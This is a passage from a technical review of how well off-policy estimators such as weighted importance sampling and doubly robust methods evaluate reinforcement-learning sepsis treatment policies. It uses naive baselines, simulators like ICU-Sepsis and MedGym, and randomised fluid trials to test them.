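| *Doctors (recorded return)* | *−4.39* | *−4.39* | | |
| Zero treatment | −4.58 | −5.61 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Alternating | −4.58 | −5.64 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −5.55 | −1.54 | 0.23 |
| Maximum treatment | −4.62 | −4.69 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −5.27 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

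In the WIS column, DQN beats the doctors by 0.60, but two naive policies that ignore the patient's condition beat them by about as much. The estimator is therefore suspect by the team's criterion. Without the naive policies, DQN's WIS score would look like a success.

DQN's F1 of 0.06 is another reason for doubt. Under one common way of calculating F1, this would mean that DQN chose the same dose as the doctor at 6% of steps. Choosing among the 25 doses at random would match the doctor at 4%. Records of doctors' treatment contain little evidence about a policy that so rarely agrees with them, even if DQN is right where the doctors are wrong. IQL agrees with the doctors most and has the lowest WIS score.

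With both bootstrapping and truncation, the naive policies no longer outscore the doctors, but DQN still does. An analyst who ran only this version would conclude that the evaluation had passed the test and that DQN improved on the doctors. But DQN's score varies by 0.67 between seeds, more than its lead of 0.52, and its agreement with the doctors is as low as before.

### The patients behind the scores

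The subgroup results suggest why the action-frequency policy won. In the whole test set, it scored 86.87 under the survival reward, 16.43 under the organ-failure reward and −3.78 under the early-warning reward. In the subgroup of patients who recovered fastest and most steadily, the action-frequency, random and maximum-treatment policies all got these same three scores. The scores are most likely the returns of a single patient, a survivor with a 15-step record, who had nearly all the weight under each policy. In the whole test set, random dosing scored close to those returns (86.80, 16.26 and −3.84).

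IQL's scores show the same pattern. They are 84.29, 10.24 and −5.83 in the whole test set, and IQL, the clone and random dosing all have exactly these scores in another subgroup. If this inference is right, the gap between the highest and lowest WIS scores in the table is the difference between the returns of two patients, both of whom survived. DQN's score of −3.79 is very close to the first patient's return, but DQN's score in that patient's subgroup varied a lot between seeds, so the −3.79 may depend on other records.

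The tie at −4.58 between zero treatment, the alternating policy and BCQ probably also comes from one shared record, but BCQ resembles zero treatment in other ways. The DR scores of BCQ and zero treatment differ by 0.01 in the table and are identical to two decimals under the other two rewards, while the alternating policy's DR scores are different. BCQ's average dose errors are close to those of zero treatment. BCQ had probably learned to recommend no drugs for most patients, which would make its tie with zero treatment less of a coincidence.

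### Inconsistent dose frequencies

Luo and colleagues report that doctors gave neither drug at only 0.144% of steps, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of 0.20 for zero treatment. A policy that always recommends the same dose can match the doctors only as often as they give that dose, so the F1 implies that doctors gave no drugs at roughly 20% of steps. The action-frequency policy's F1 of zero seems too low, since its most probable dose supposedly accounts for 13.9% of steps.

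Random dosing and the alternating policy have the same F1 score as zero treatment on the whole test set and in every subgroup. The code probably compares only each policy's most probable dose with the doctor's, and breaks ties by choosing the first dose on the list, which is no drug. The simplest explanation for the other discrepancies is that the printed frequencies and the scoring code number the 25 doses in different orders.

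If the same mismatch affected the importance weights, the action-frequency policy assigned the frequencies to the wrong doses. It would still be a fixed mix of doses that ignores the patient, so its win over the doctors would still count against the estimator. But its score would no longer measure what doctors gain by matching treatments to patients.

### Doubly robust scores on another scale

Every DR score in the table is above −4.39. Taken literally, this means that all five naive policies beat the doctors, with maximum treatment ahead by more than four points. But the DR scores are almost certainly on a different scale from the recorded return. They hardly change with the reward:

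| Reward | Recorded return | Range of the ten DR scores | Clone's DR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 61.54 | −0.95 to −0.35 | −0.54 |
| Organ failure | 9.47 | −0.76 to −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Early warning | −4.39 | −1.55 to −0.14 | −0.36 |

A clone of the doctors should score close to the recorded return, but under the survival reward its score is off by 62 points. If an analyst applies the criterion to these scores anyway, every naive policy beats the doctors under the early-warning reward and loses to them under the other two, regardless of how good the policies are.

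The model of future returns may be partly to blame. Luo and colleagues found that its errors clustered around 100 under the survival reward and around 15 under the organ-failure reward, which are the sizes of the rewards for survival or death. A model that predicted values near zero for everyone would make errors of about that size. If most patients' importance weights were also close to zero, the DR estimate would be corrected very little and would stay near zero too. The team blames errors in both the behaviour model and the value model.

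The clone is a fairer standard here than the recorded return because its score is calculated the same way as the other policies' scores. Maximum treatment scores higher than the clone under all three rewards, by 0.08 to 0.17, so the DR estimates look unreliable even if we ignore the difference in scale.

### Other rewards and the count of wins

Luo and colleagues report that, under the survival reward, learned policies generally beat naive ones. CQL's WIS score was 89.37 and DQN's was 87.62, against 86.87 for the action-frequency policy. But both leads are smaller than the spread between random seeds, and IQL and BCQ only tied with the zero-treatment policy at 84.29.

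The scores still aren't credible, even though this ranking is more plausible. A survivor's return is at least 84.29, because records have at most 18 steps. If the average record has about 13 steps, as in the cohort of Gottesman and colleagues, the average return with no deaths would be about 89. CQL's score would then mean almost no deaths, compared with about 15% mortality under the doctors. The clone's score of 86.66 would mean that imitating the doctors reduces mortality to about 1%.

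Under the organ-failure reward, the action-frequency policy had the highest WIS score and random dosing had the second highest, ahead of the clone and all four reinforcement-learning policies. The action-frequency policy therefore came first under two of the three rewards.

The team summarises the results by counting wins, the number of times a policy has the best score on a metric. There are 27 comparisons on the whole test set, nine for each reward. Naive policies win five, all on versions of WIS. The count ignores uncertainty, so the action-frequency policy's lead of 0.01 over DQN counts the same as a lead of ten points. It also counts related metrics separately, so one heavily weighted patient can produce several wins.

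Luo and colleagues don't apply their criterion consistently to the subgroups. They cite the results for patients who recovered quickly but unsteadily as evidence that reinforcement learning can find better treatments than imitation. In this subgroup, CQL scored −1.90 under the early-warning reward, the clone −3.01 and the doctors −3.41. But the random, alternating and action-frequency policies also beat the doctors there, so by the team's own criterion the estimator is as suspect for this subgroup as for the whole test set.

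The naive policies' scores also varied much more across subgroups than the doctors' returns. Under the survival reward, random dosing scored higher than the doctors in six of the 12 subgroups and lower in the other six. In ten subgroups, its score was above 84 or below −84, close to the return of a single patient who lived or died. The doctors' returns ranged from 23 to 79.

### Calibrating the behaviour model

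Poor behaviour probabilities could have caused the naive wins, so Luo and colleagues adjusted them by *temperature scaling*. If $z_a$ is the behaviour model's raw score for dose $a$, the adjusted probability is

$$\hat\pi_T(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{z_{a'}/T}}.$$

They chose the temperature $T$ that made the recorded doses in the validation set most probable. The probabilities become more even when $T$ is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. After the adjustment, more of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

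As a result, small denominators became smaller, and the largest weights under random dosing became larger. With two possible doses, for example, a temperature of 0.8 reduces a probability of 2% to about 0.8%, so a patient who received that dose gets about 2.6 times as much weight.

The naive policies kept most of their wins over the doctors after calibration. Across five naive policies, four versions of WIS and three rewards, they won 35 of 60 comparisons before calibration and 33 after it. The net change came entirely from the early-warning reward, where random dosing's WIS score fell from −3.84 to −4.47, below the doctors' return. The action-frequency policy still scored −3.78.

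Truncation changed random dosing's calibrated score much more than its original score. With truncation, random dosing scored 84.30, 10.26 and −5.82 under the three rewards, almost exactly the scores of the patient who seems to have determined IQL's result. Truncation had probably moved most of the weight from one patient to another.

Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration may increase the variance of the estimates and isn't always helpful. But the larger weights may be right if doctors really do give a dose very rarely. A single temperature also can't correct the model for one dose without changing the probabilities of all the others. Naive policies still won after calibration, but the experiment can't show whether the calibrated estimates were further from the truth than the uncalibrated ones.

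### Limits of the study

The four reinforcement-learning policies used a single linear layer, with the last 12 hours of measurements as input. Luo and colleagues chose this simple design so that differences between algorithms wouldn't depend on the details of larger networks. But the clone used a recurrent network, a more flexible type that processes a sequence step by step, so its advantage over some of the learned policies may come from the network and not from imitation. This complicates the comparison between learning methods, but it doesn't affect the naive policies' higher scores than the doctors, since the naive policies use no network.

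The team fitted the behaviour model and the value model on the training and test patients together, and used the validation patients to choose between versions. Hanna and colleagues found that estimating behaviour probabilities from the evaluation records can reduce the error. Reusing the test patients is more of a problem for DR, because its estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the value model is fitted on separate data.

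The behaviour model and the clone were both recurrent networks trained to predict doctors' doses. The behaviour model's F1 was 0.7 on both the patients used to fit it and the validation patients, while the clone's was 0.31 on the test patients. If these figures are comparable, the clone was a poor copy of the behaviour model, and its importance ratios would often have been far from one. That could help explain why its WIS score under the survival reward was 25 points above the doctors' return.

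All the results come from one hospital and one disease, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. The study gives strong evidence that WIS can fail on this widely used dataset, but little evidence about how often it fails on others.

### Later uses of the test

In an early follow-up, *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) proposed a policy that infers safety limits from doctors' treatment decisions. Their results table has the same early-warning scores as Luo and colleagues' for the five naive and four reinforcement-learning policies, and adds a WIS score of −3.51 for their own. It omits the doctors' recorded return, so readers can't see that two of the naive policies outscored the doctors. Fang and colleagues describe the naive policies as worst-case benchmarks, but beating such a benchmark means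 little if the estimator already scores it above real doctors.

The added policy may not be comparable with the others. Its DR score of −3.08 was lower than every other DR score in the table but fairly close to its own WIS score, which suggests the two studies calculated DR on different scales. Fang and colleagues also report that their policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11, yet its average error for that drug was 1.13. Zero treatment had an error of only 0.32 in the original study. A policy with such low doses should have had an error close to zero treatment's on the same records, so the two studies probably used different patients or measured doses differently.

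Luo's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (2025), repeats the sepsis study and then applies the test to insulin dosing in intensive care. The insulin test had five dose levels and ten naive policies, some of which gave a fixed dose at random intervals. The clinicians' recorded return was 95.65. The WIS score for giving no insulin was 36.96, 36.93, 59.41 or 74.73, depending on which of four similar behaviour models supplied the probabilities. No naive policy beat the clinicians under any estimator, although two of the bootstrapped intervals for zero insulin extended above the clinicians' return.

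The thesis sums hourly rewards, which may have made the test easy to pass. Each hour earns a reward between 0 and 1, and clinicians average 0.8575, so their return of 95.65 corresponds to about 112 hours. Random dosing scored about 26.5, which clinicians would earn in about 31 hours. Evaluating a policy that differs from clinical practice tends to put most of the weight on short records, as it did in Gottesman and colleagues' data. If every hour adds a positive reward, those records have low returns even when the patients did well.

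Luo preferred an estimator that pools the four behaviour models and averages over bootstrap samples. With this estimator, zero insulin scored 21.64, lower than with any of the four models separately. Maximum insulin scored −26.31, although no return could be below zero. Luo attributes the negative score to limiting the weights. That can't be the cause under WIS, because a weighted average of non-negative returns is never negative, however small the weights. The calculation probably contains an error or uses another scale.

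An estimator that scores every policy too low will pass the naive test, because the clinicians' return is calculated directly from the data and so isn't lowered. It will also make learned policies look worse than clinicians. In the thesis, none of the six reinforcement-learning policies outscored the clinicians, and CQL came closest at 90.41. Luo considers this realistic, and it may be, but an estimator with a downward bias would have produced the same result.

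The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) calls the evaluation of treatment policies largely inconsistent across studies and recommends a standard benchmark. Importance weighting remains in use. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reports weighted importance sampling, a per-decision version and a doubly robust estimate for intensive-care treatment. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study with four treatment options, limits each step's ratio to 10 but doesn't limit the product of the ratios, so six steps at the limit would give a patient a weight of one million.

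Pei and colleagues used random dosing to test the estimators. The estimates for random dosing had opposite signs under DR and fitted Q evaluation, which the researchers attribute to the methods' sensitivity to importance weights and to the outcome model. They caution that this disagreement doesn't make the outcome model's ranking of the policies reliable.

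## Checks against policies whose true value is known

In a simulator, an analyst can run random, copied and learned policies and count the surviving patients to measure each policy's true value. The analyst can then check whether an estimator that scores the naive policies correctly also scores the learned ones correctly. Hospital records don't allow this check, because nobody can confirm from them that random dosing should score low.

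### Random dosing in the ICU-Sepsis simulator

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulator built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. It has 716 states and the usual 25 doses. The return is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given dose is the share of recorded patients given that dose in the first state who moved to the second.

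Some doses are too rare in a given state for this to work. If doctors gave a dose 20 times or fewer in a state, the simulator replaces it with a randomly chosen dose that was more common in that state. Choudhary and colleagues also built a looser variant that replaces only doses given five times or fewer. They ran the following policies in both versions. The five learned policies come from standard algorithms that improve by trial and error inside the simulator.

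| Policy | Survival, ICU-Sepsis | Survival, looser variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Sarsa | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Q-learning | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Best possible policy | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In ICU-Sepsis, random dosing ties with the clinicians because of how the simulator handles rare doses. Suppose $k$ of the 25 doses are common enough to keep. The random policy picks each of them directly with probability 1/25, and also reaches each of them through the replacement rule. The total probability of each is

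$$\frac{1}{25}+\frac{25-k}{25}\cdot\frac1k=\frac1k.$$

Random dosing therefore means choosing with equal probability among doses that doctors often gave to similar patients, so the tie is not evidence that real patients would do as well on truly random doses. The gap in true value is also so small that if an estimator ranked random dosing first here, it would prove little about the estimator.

The algorithms needed about 105,000 to 387,000 simulated patients to converge, far more than the 17,000 real patients the simulator was based on. Sarsa's final policy scored only one point above random dosing.

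### A model that passes the naive checks and still overrates its best policy

The simulator is itself a kind of off-policy estimate, since it is a model fitted to the records and then used to run other policies. The recorded survival rate was 0.77, so the naive checks can be applied to the simulator too. The looser variant does better on them than ICU-Sepsis does. Its copy of the clinicians' policy scores 0.77, the same as the recorded rate, and random dosing scores three points lower.

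Yet the variant estimates 96% survival under its best policy, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unreasonably high. They suspect that the policy relies on rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes. In a simplified case where 77% of patients survive regardless of dose, six patients who received the same dose will all survive 21% of the time. With 21 patients, the chance is 0.4%. The model has 17,900 combinations of state and dose, so an algorithm that searches them for the best results will find many that look good by chance.

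To test the explanation, the team made randomly chosen doses unavailable and reran the policies 32 times for each setting. A policy that depends on a few lucky doses should do much worse when those doses disappear, so its results should vary more from run to run. The results did vary more in the variant than in ICU-Sepsis.

Random dosing and copying can't reveal this fault because neither selects doses for their high estimated values. Both sample overestimated and underestimated doses alike, so the errors largely average out. The failures in the sepsis studies were different, because a few heavily weighted patients raised the scores of naive and learned policies together.

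The copy does reveal another fault, in length of stay. In ICU-Sepsis, simulated patients under the clinicians' policy stay for 9.2 steps on average, compared with 13.3 in the records. This difference doesn't affect the score when survival is undiscounted, but it would with the discount of 0.99 per step that Komorowski and colleagues used. The copy would then score roughly 0.78 × 0.99^8.2, or 0.72, and the recorded return would be about 0.77 × 0.99^12.3, or 0.68. Discounting would therefore turn a nearly exact match with the recorded return into a four-point error.

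### Estimators tested on simulated sepsis patients

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) tested estimators on a simplified version of ICU-Sepsis. They merged the states into 48 groups, plus three end states, and simulated sets of records with 24 to 160 patients and 5, 10 or 20 steps. They could calculate each target policy's true value exactly from the simulator. They did the same for three other problems: navigating a grid, treating tumours, and balancing drivers and passengers in a taxi market.

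Their own estimator, InCOPE, is a neural network trained on thousands of invented decision problems with known answers. Given new records and a target policy, it predicts the policy's value without further training. The table shows the average absolute error of InCOPE and several standard estimators.

| Estimator | Grid | Tumour | Taxi market | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
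| FQE | 0.982 | 2.329 | 13.248 | 0.467 |
| Fitted model of the environment | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| Model with importance-weighted correction | 0.990 | 2.083 | 8.578 | 0.361 |
| InCOPE, trained for each problem | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |
| InCOPE, trained and used without records | 0.812 | 1.134 | 1.054 | 0.093 |
| Same guess every time | 1.093 | 3.757 | 1.897 | 0.109 |

The guess in the last row is the average value in the invented training problems, so it doesn't depend on the records or the target policy. The last two rows come from separate test sets, but these should be comparable, since InCOPE's error on sepsis was similar on all of them (0.065 to 0.072).

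The constant guess is a naive baseline for estimators, just as random dosing is one for policies. For sepsis, it does better than every standard estimator in the study, because the true values differ little from one another and 24 to 160 patients are too few for the standard methods to measure them well. In the tumour problem, it is the worst method in the table, so the sepsis result isn't a general argument against using records.

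InCOPE's low error in sepsis also comes more from its training than from the patients' records. Its error was 0.093 without any records and 0.072 with them in the same comparison. An analyst who used it on a real hospital's data would rely heavily on how closely the invented problems it was trained on resemble that hospital.

### Why FQE scored random dosing too low

The FQE version that Yu and colleagues tested keeps a separate value for every combination of step, state and dose. With 20 steps, 48 living states and 25 doses, there are 24,000 combinations, but 160 patients supply at most 3,200 observations. Each combination without an observation gets a value of zero.

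Since the rewards are for survival and never negative, the zeros lower the estimates. If 160 patients start evenly spread over the 48 groups, about three start in each, so at most 13% of the random policy's first doses have a matching record. The rest count as zero, and the same thing happens at later steps. Random dosing would therefore score close to zero, well below the recorded return.

An analyst who checked only that random dosing scored below the recorded policy would accept this estimator, even though its average error was almost half of the scale from 0 to 1. Evaluating a copy of the behaviour policy would expose the fault. The behaviour policy in this study spreads half of its probability evenly over all 25 doses, so an exact copy also places much of its probability on combinations with no observations, and its score would be far below the recorded return.

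In another experiment, Yu and colleagues did include a target policy identical to the behaviour policy. They varied the difference between the two policies from zero upwards, using 48 simulated sepsis patients and ten steps. Even at zero difference, the standard estimators had larger average errors than InCOPE.

### A random policy that is easy to evaluate

Random dosing is one of the five target policies in the sepsis comparison. For each state, let $z_a$ be how much better dose $a$ is than the average dose, in standard deviations, if later doses are random. The softmax function turns such scores into probabilities, with higher scores getting higher probabilities. The behaviour and target policies are then

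$$\pi_b=\tfrac12\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\pm\tfrac{0.6}{0.86}\,z\right)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{25},\qquad \pi_e=0.98\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{q}{0.75}\,z\right)+0.02\cdot\tfrac1{25},$$

where $q$ is −1.5, −0.75, 0, 0.75 or 1.5. A negative $q$ favours worse doses and a positive one favours better doses. At zero, every dose has a probability of 1/25.

The five policies thus range from deliberately harmful to deliberately good, with random dosing in the middle. They would be a good test of whether an estimator can rank policies correctly. Yu and colleagues instead report the average size of the errors, which doesn't show whether the ranking is correct. An estimator that scored every policy 0.3 too low would still rank them perfectly despite its large error.

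Their random policy is also much easier to evaluate than the one in the hospital studies. The behaviour policy gives every dose a probability of at least 2%, so if the analyst knows the true probabilities, a single step can at most double a patient's weight. Random dosing is closer to the behaviour policy than the other four target policies are.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which determines roughly how many records importance sampling needs, shows how large the difference is. If the $z$ scores are roughly bell-shaped, the divergence of random dosing from the behaviour policy is about 0.06 per step, or 0.75 over 13 steps, so importance sampling needs about $e^{0.75}$, or two, records. The same calculation with the dose frequencies that Luo and colleagues printed gave about 4,500 records. An estimator that scores random dosing well in this simulator could still fail badly on real sepsis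 records, where many doses are rare.

### Accuracy, ranking and two versions of FQE

FQE's poor results are surprising given the older benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues, where it came close to the best overall performer in 23.7% of conditions, more often than any other regression method. They recommended it particularly when the target policy is far from the behaviour policy, and found that it did best when data were limited. Both circumstances apply to the simulated sepsis records.

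The two studies used different versions of FQE. Voloshin and colleagues fitted a single function to the observations from all time steps, so data from a patient's second step also affect the estimate for the tenth. Yu and colleagues fitted each step separately. Their fitted model of the environment did combine the steps, and its error was 0.211 in sepsis, compared with 0.467 for FQE, and 1.368 in the taxi market, compared with 13.248. The model also handles missing observations differently, so combining the steps may not explain the whole improvement. But whether FQE combines the steps can matter more than the choice between FQE and another method, and a paper that reports only that it used FQE omits this detail.

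Voloshin and colleagues tested estimators on problems ranging from two steps to a car-racing video game with 1,000 steps. Long horizons and large differences between policies made every type of estimator less accurate. When the estimated behaviour probabilities were poor, importance weighting and doubly robust methods did worse than simple regression, which agrees with the hospital evidence. In a problem that hid part of the state from the estimators, the doubly robust methods did much better than regression.

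They measured accuracy as the squared error divided by the square of the true value. This allows comparisons between problems with different reward scales but, like average error, doesn't measure how well an estimator ranks policies. Tang and Wiens instead compared estimators by how well they ranked candidate policies for simulated sepsis patients. FQE ranked them best but required a lot of computation.

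Their result is compatible with the large errors in the later study, because an error shared by all the policies doesn't change their ranking. The ranking of the learned policies may therefore still be right when a copy check fails. But an analyst can't then compare the policies' scores with the doctors' recorded return, which doesn't contain the estimator's error.

### When a copy would beat the learned policies

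Copying the recorded decisions can be a weak or strong baseline, depending on who made them. In ICU-Sepsis, the clinicians' policy was no better than random, and every learning algorithm beat it. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides an example where copying is a strong baseline.

The team built a separate simulator for each sepsis patient by fitting a neural network and simplified physiological equations to that patient's record. A policy controls oxygen, vasopressors and fluids for 96 hours. In the offline experiment, the behaviour policy had already trained on the patient's own simulator. The team ran it five times per patient, with 20 decisions per run and small random changes to the doses, and other algorithms learned from the resulting records. The team then ran the learned policies on the simulators of ten test patients.

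| Policy | Final organ-failure score (lower is better) | Time with lactate in the safe range |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 5.16 | 100.0% |
| Guarded CQL, patient's own records | 5.82 | 99.9% |
| Guarded CQL, records of similar patients | 7.00 | 89.7% |
| Guarded CQL, records of all training patients | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Deep Q-network, patient's own records | 7.81 | 83.7% |
| Deep Q-network, records of similar patients | 7.74 | 89.1% |
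| Deep Q-network, records of all training patients | 9.34 | 78.8% |

Guarded CQL is conservative Q-learning with an extra penalty for choices far from the recorded ones. None of the six learned policies did as well on average as the policy that produced their data. The table doesn't include a cloned policy, but an accurate copy of each patient's behaviour policy would have ended near 5.16 and beaten all six.

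It is less clear how well a single clone trained on all patients would do. Each patient's records came from a different policy, so the clone would learn a mixture of 100 policies and might not suit any patient well. The same problem affected the learned policies. Guarded CQL scored 1.24 points worse when trained on all patients' records than when trained on the patient's own.

This behaviour policy was trained on a simulator of the same patient it treated, so it is probably much harder to beat than doctors are. Its advantage therefore doesn't show that learned policies can't improve on medical practice. But a clone can still be the best policy available, as this result shows, so an estimator that ranks a clone above several learned policies isn't necessarily wrong.

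Wang and colleagues also applied the method to acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Guarded CQL trained on a patient's own records kept blood pressure above the safe minimum 86.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the individually trained policy on the same fixed schedule. If that policy produced the records, as in the sepsis experiment, guarded CQL did better than the policy it learned from. But with only ten patients and standard deviations of 20 to 27 percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

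EpiCare, a simulator of long-term treatment that Hargrave and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a written standard-of-care rule in place of doctors. According to *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), the rule estimates how well each treatment works, updates the estimate as results come in, and avoids treatments that could push symptoms past a danger threshold. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of EpiCare with 16 treatments, in which remission earns 64 points, an adverse event loses 64, and treatment subtracts between one and four.

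Such a rule is hard to copy from a patient's current symptoms alone, because its choice also depends on earlier results. With hospital records, an analyst who finds a gap between the clone's estimated return and the recorded return can't tell whether the clone or the estimator caused it. In EpiCare, the analyst can run both the original rule and the clone, subtract the difference in their returns from the gap, and attribute only the remainder to the estimator.

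### Simulators in which a naive policy may deserve to win

The naive checks assume that nobody would do well under random doses or no treatment. A simulator doesn't have to agree. In the sepsis version of MedGym, the equations for blood lactate and urine output are

$$\frac{d\,\text{Lac}}{dt}=k_7\,\text{Vaso}+k_8\,h(\text{SpO}_2)-k_9[\text{Lac}]^+-k_{10}\,\text{Fluid},$$

$$\frac{d\,\text{Urine}}{dt}=k_{11}\,\text{Fluid}-k_{12}[\text{Lac}]^+-k_{13}\,\text{Vaso}.$$

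Here $h$ rises when blood oxygen is low, and the plus signs mean that negative values count as zero. Vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, both of which are bad for the patient. The equations give them no direct benefit, and the six measurements don't include blood pressure, which doctors use vasopressors to raise. The neural network part of the simulator could add a benefit, but it would have to learn that benefit from a single patient's record.

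The reward also penalizes vasopressors in two ways. The organ-failure score adds points for the dose itself, as the clinical version does, and the reward subtracts a further penalty for using them. Giving none might therefore be a good policy for many simulated patients. If an estimator ranked that policy first, the analyst would have to run it before concluding the estimator was wrong.

Wang and colleagues account for a related problem in their hypotension reward, though their main results don't include a constant policy. The reward is highest for any mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg and lower outside that range. They explain that if the reward simply rose with blood pressure, always giving the maximum dose would be the best policy. An estimator that ranked that policy first would then be correct, and the problem would be the reward.

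## What follows when a naive policy wins or loses

Outside a simulator, an analyst can't run a winning naive policy to see whether it deserved to win. Any conclusion about the estimator therefore depends on an argument. The one behind Luo and colleagues' criterion has two premises:

1. The doctors' policy is truly better than the naive policy.
2. The estimator scores the naive policy above the doctors' recorded return.

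If both are true, the estimator has made an error, either by chance or through bias. Let $V_b$ and $V_n$ be the true values of the doctors' policy and the naive policy, $\bar G$ the recorded return and $\hat V_n$ the naive policy's score. Then

$$(\hat V_n-V_n)-(\bar G-V_b)=(V_b-V_n)+(\hat V_n-\bar G).$$

The error in the naive policy's score minus the error in the recorded return equals the margin of the win plus the true gap, which is the doctors' true value minus the naive policy's. The recorded return has only ordinary sampling error, about 1.5 points for a test set of 2,100 patients with 15% mortality and a reward of ±100. In Luo and colleagues' data, zero treatment beat the doctors by 22.75 points under that reward. If the doctors are at least as good as zero treatment, then zero treatment's score was too high by roughly 23 points or more.

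Critics usually want to conclude that the learned policy's score is wrong too. That follows only if the same fault affects both scores, which is plausible when both depend on a handful of records but much less so when the learned policy stays close to what the doctors did. In Matsson and colleagues' arthritis data, random treatment outscored the clinicians with an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.3, but the estimate for the most-common-action rule had an ESS of 406, so the random policy's win is little reason to doubt that second estimate.

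### Three kinds of win

A naive policy's win means different things depending on whether it beat the recorded return or a learned policy, and on whether it ignores the patient's state or copies the doctors. Luo and colleagues' early-warning results include all the combinations discussed here.

When a policy that ignores the patient's state beats the recorded return, as the action-frequency policy did, the most likely cause is an error in the estimator. No learning algorithm is involved, so bad training can't be the cause. The only other explanation is that the doctors' choices are no better than a fixed mix of doses.

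When a naive policy beats a learned one, the fault may lie in the learning rather than the estimator. A learned policy can actually be worse than random, especially if it recommends doses for which it had little data. In the ICU-Sepsis simulator, one standard algorithm's true survival rate ended only a point above that of random dosing. The doctors' recorded return helps to separate the two explanations. In Luo and colleagues' table, random dosing beat conservative Q-learning, but it also beat the doctors, which suggests that the estimator is at fault. If random dosing had scored well below the doctors and still above the learned policy, bad learning would have been a more likely explanation.

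A cloned policy that beats a learned one may really be better, because the clone imitates trained doctors while the learned policy departs from them based on limited data. Luo and colleagues' clone scored −4.22 and their implicit Q-learning policy −5.83. That order is plausible, so it should not count as a failed check. To test the estimator, the analyst should compare the clone's score with the recorded return.

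### Could the naive policy really be as good?

Trials of fluid treatment give some reason to doubt the assumption that doctors are better. Three large randomised trials compared giving less fluid with giving more.

*Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues) reported the CLASSIC trial of intensive-care patients. *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reported CLOVERS, in which most patients were still in the emergency department. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) reported the newest trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which also enrolled patients in emergency departments.

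| Trial | Patients enrolled | Median fluid, lower and higher group | Deaths, lower and higher group | Difference in deaths, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | 1,798 and 3,811 ml | 42.3% and 42.1% | 0.1 (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | 1,267 and 3,400 ml | 14.0% and 14.9% | −0.9 (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | 1,140 and 2,248 ml | 16.4% and 14.4% | 2.0 (−2.6 to 6.6) |

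Deaths are those within 90 days, except that CLOVERS counted only deaths before discharge home. The fluid volumes cover the whole stay in intensive care for CLASSIC and the first 24 hours for the other two. The last interval comes from a simple calculation using the numbers of deaths.

Roughly halving the fluid made no detectable difference to survival in any of the trials. If the dose matters so little, a policy that ignores the patient might do about as well as a doctor, and a sound estimator would then rank it above the doctor about half the time.

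None of these trials tested a policy that ignores the patient, so they support this objection less than they seem to. In CLASSIC's restrictive group, doctors could still give fluid for severe hypoperfusion (too little blood reaching the organs), documented fluid losses, or dehydration and electrolyte problems, according to the sub-study *Restrictive versus standard intravenous fluid therapy and NTproBNP in ICU patients*. They could also give enough to maintain a daily intake of one litre. CLOVERS allowed "rescue" fluids in one group and "rescue" vasopressors in the other, and doctors could override either protocol. In ARISE FLUIDS, doctors reassessed patients every hour for the first six hours.

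In CLOVERS, 59% of the restrictive group received vasopressors, compared with 37% of the liberal group, so the restrictive group didn't simply get less treatment. The trial compared prioritizing vasopressors with prioritizing fluids, and both treatments remained available to everyone.

Equal average results also don't show that matching treatment to patients is worthless. Suppose half of patients have a 90% chance of survival with high fluids and 70% with low fluids, and the other half have the reverse. Giving everyone high fluids saves 80%, and so does giving everyone low fluids or choosing at random. A trial comparing the first two policies would find no difference, but a doctor who could tell the two kinds of patient apart would save 90%.

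Effects as large as this are probably rare in sepsis. Neither Shapiro and colleagues nor Peake and colleagues found clear differences between their prespecified subgroups, although many of the intervals were wide. But there is direct evidence that tailoring treatment helps. In *Fluids in sepsis*, McMullan and Silversides (2026) describe ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a trial in which clinicians adjusted treatment to each patient's circulation, judged by how quickly colour returned to the skin after pressure. Compared with usual care, this improved a combined measure of death, time on life support and length of stay.

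The trials also can't establish that the two strategies are equal. The meta-analysis *Lower vs Higher Fluid Volumes in Adult Patients With Sepsis* concludes that fluid volume probably makes little or no difference to mortality, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out benefit or harm. In ARISE FLUIDS, the interval for the relative risk of death with less fluid ran from 15% lower to 54% higher.

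### What survives the objection

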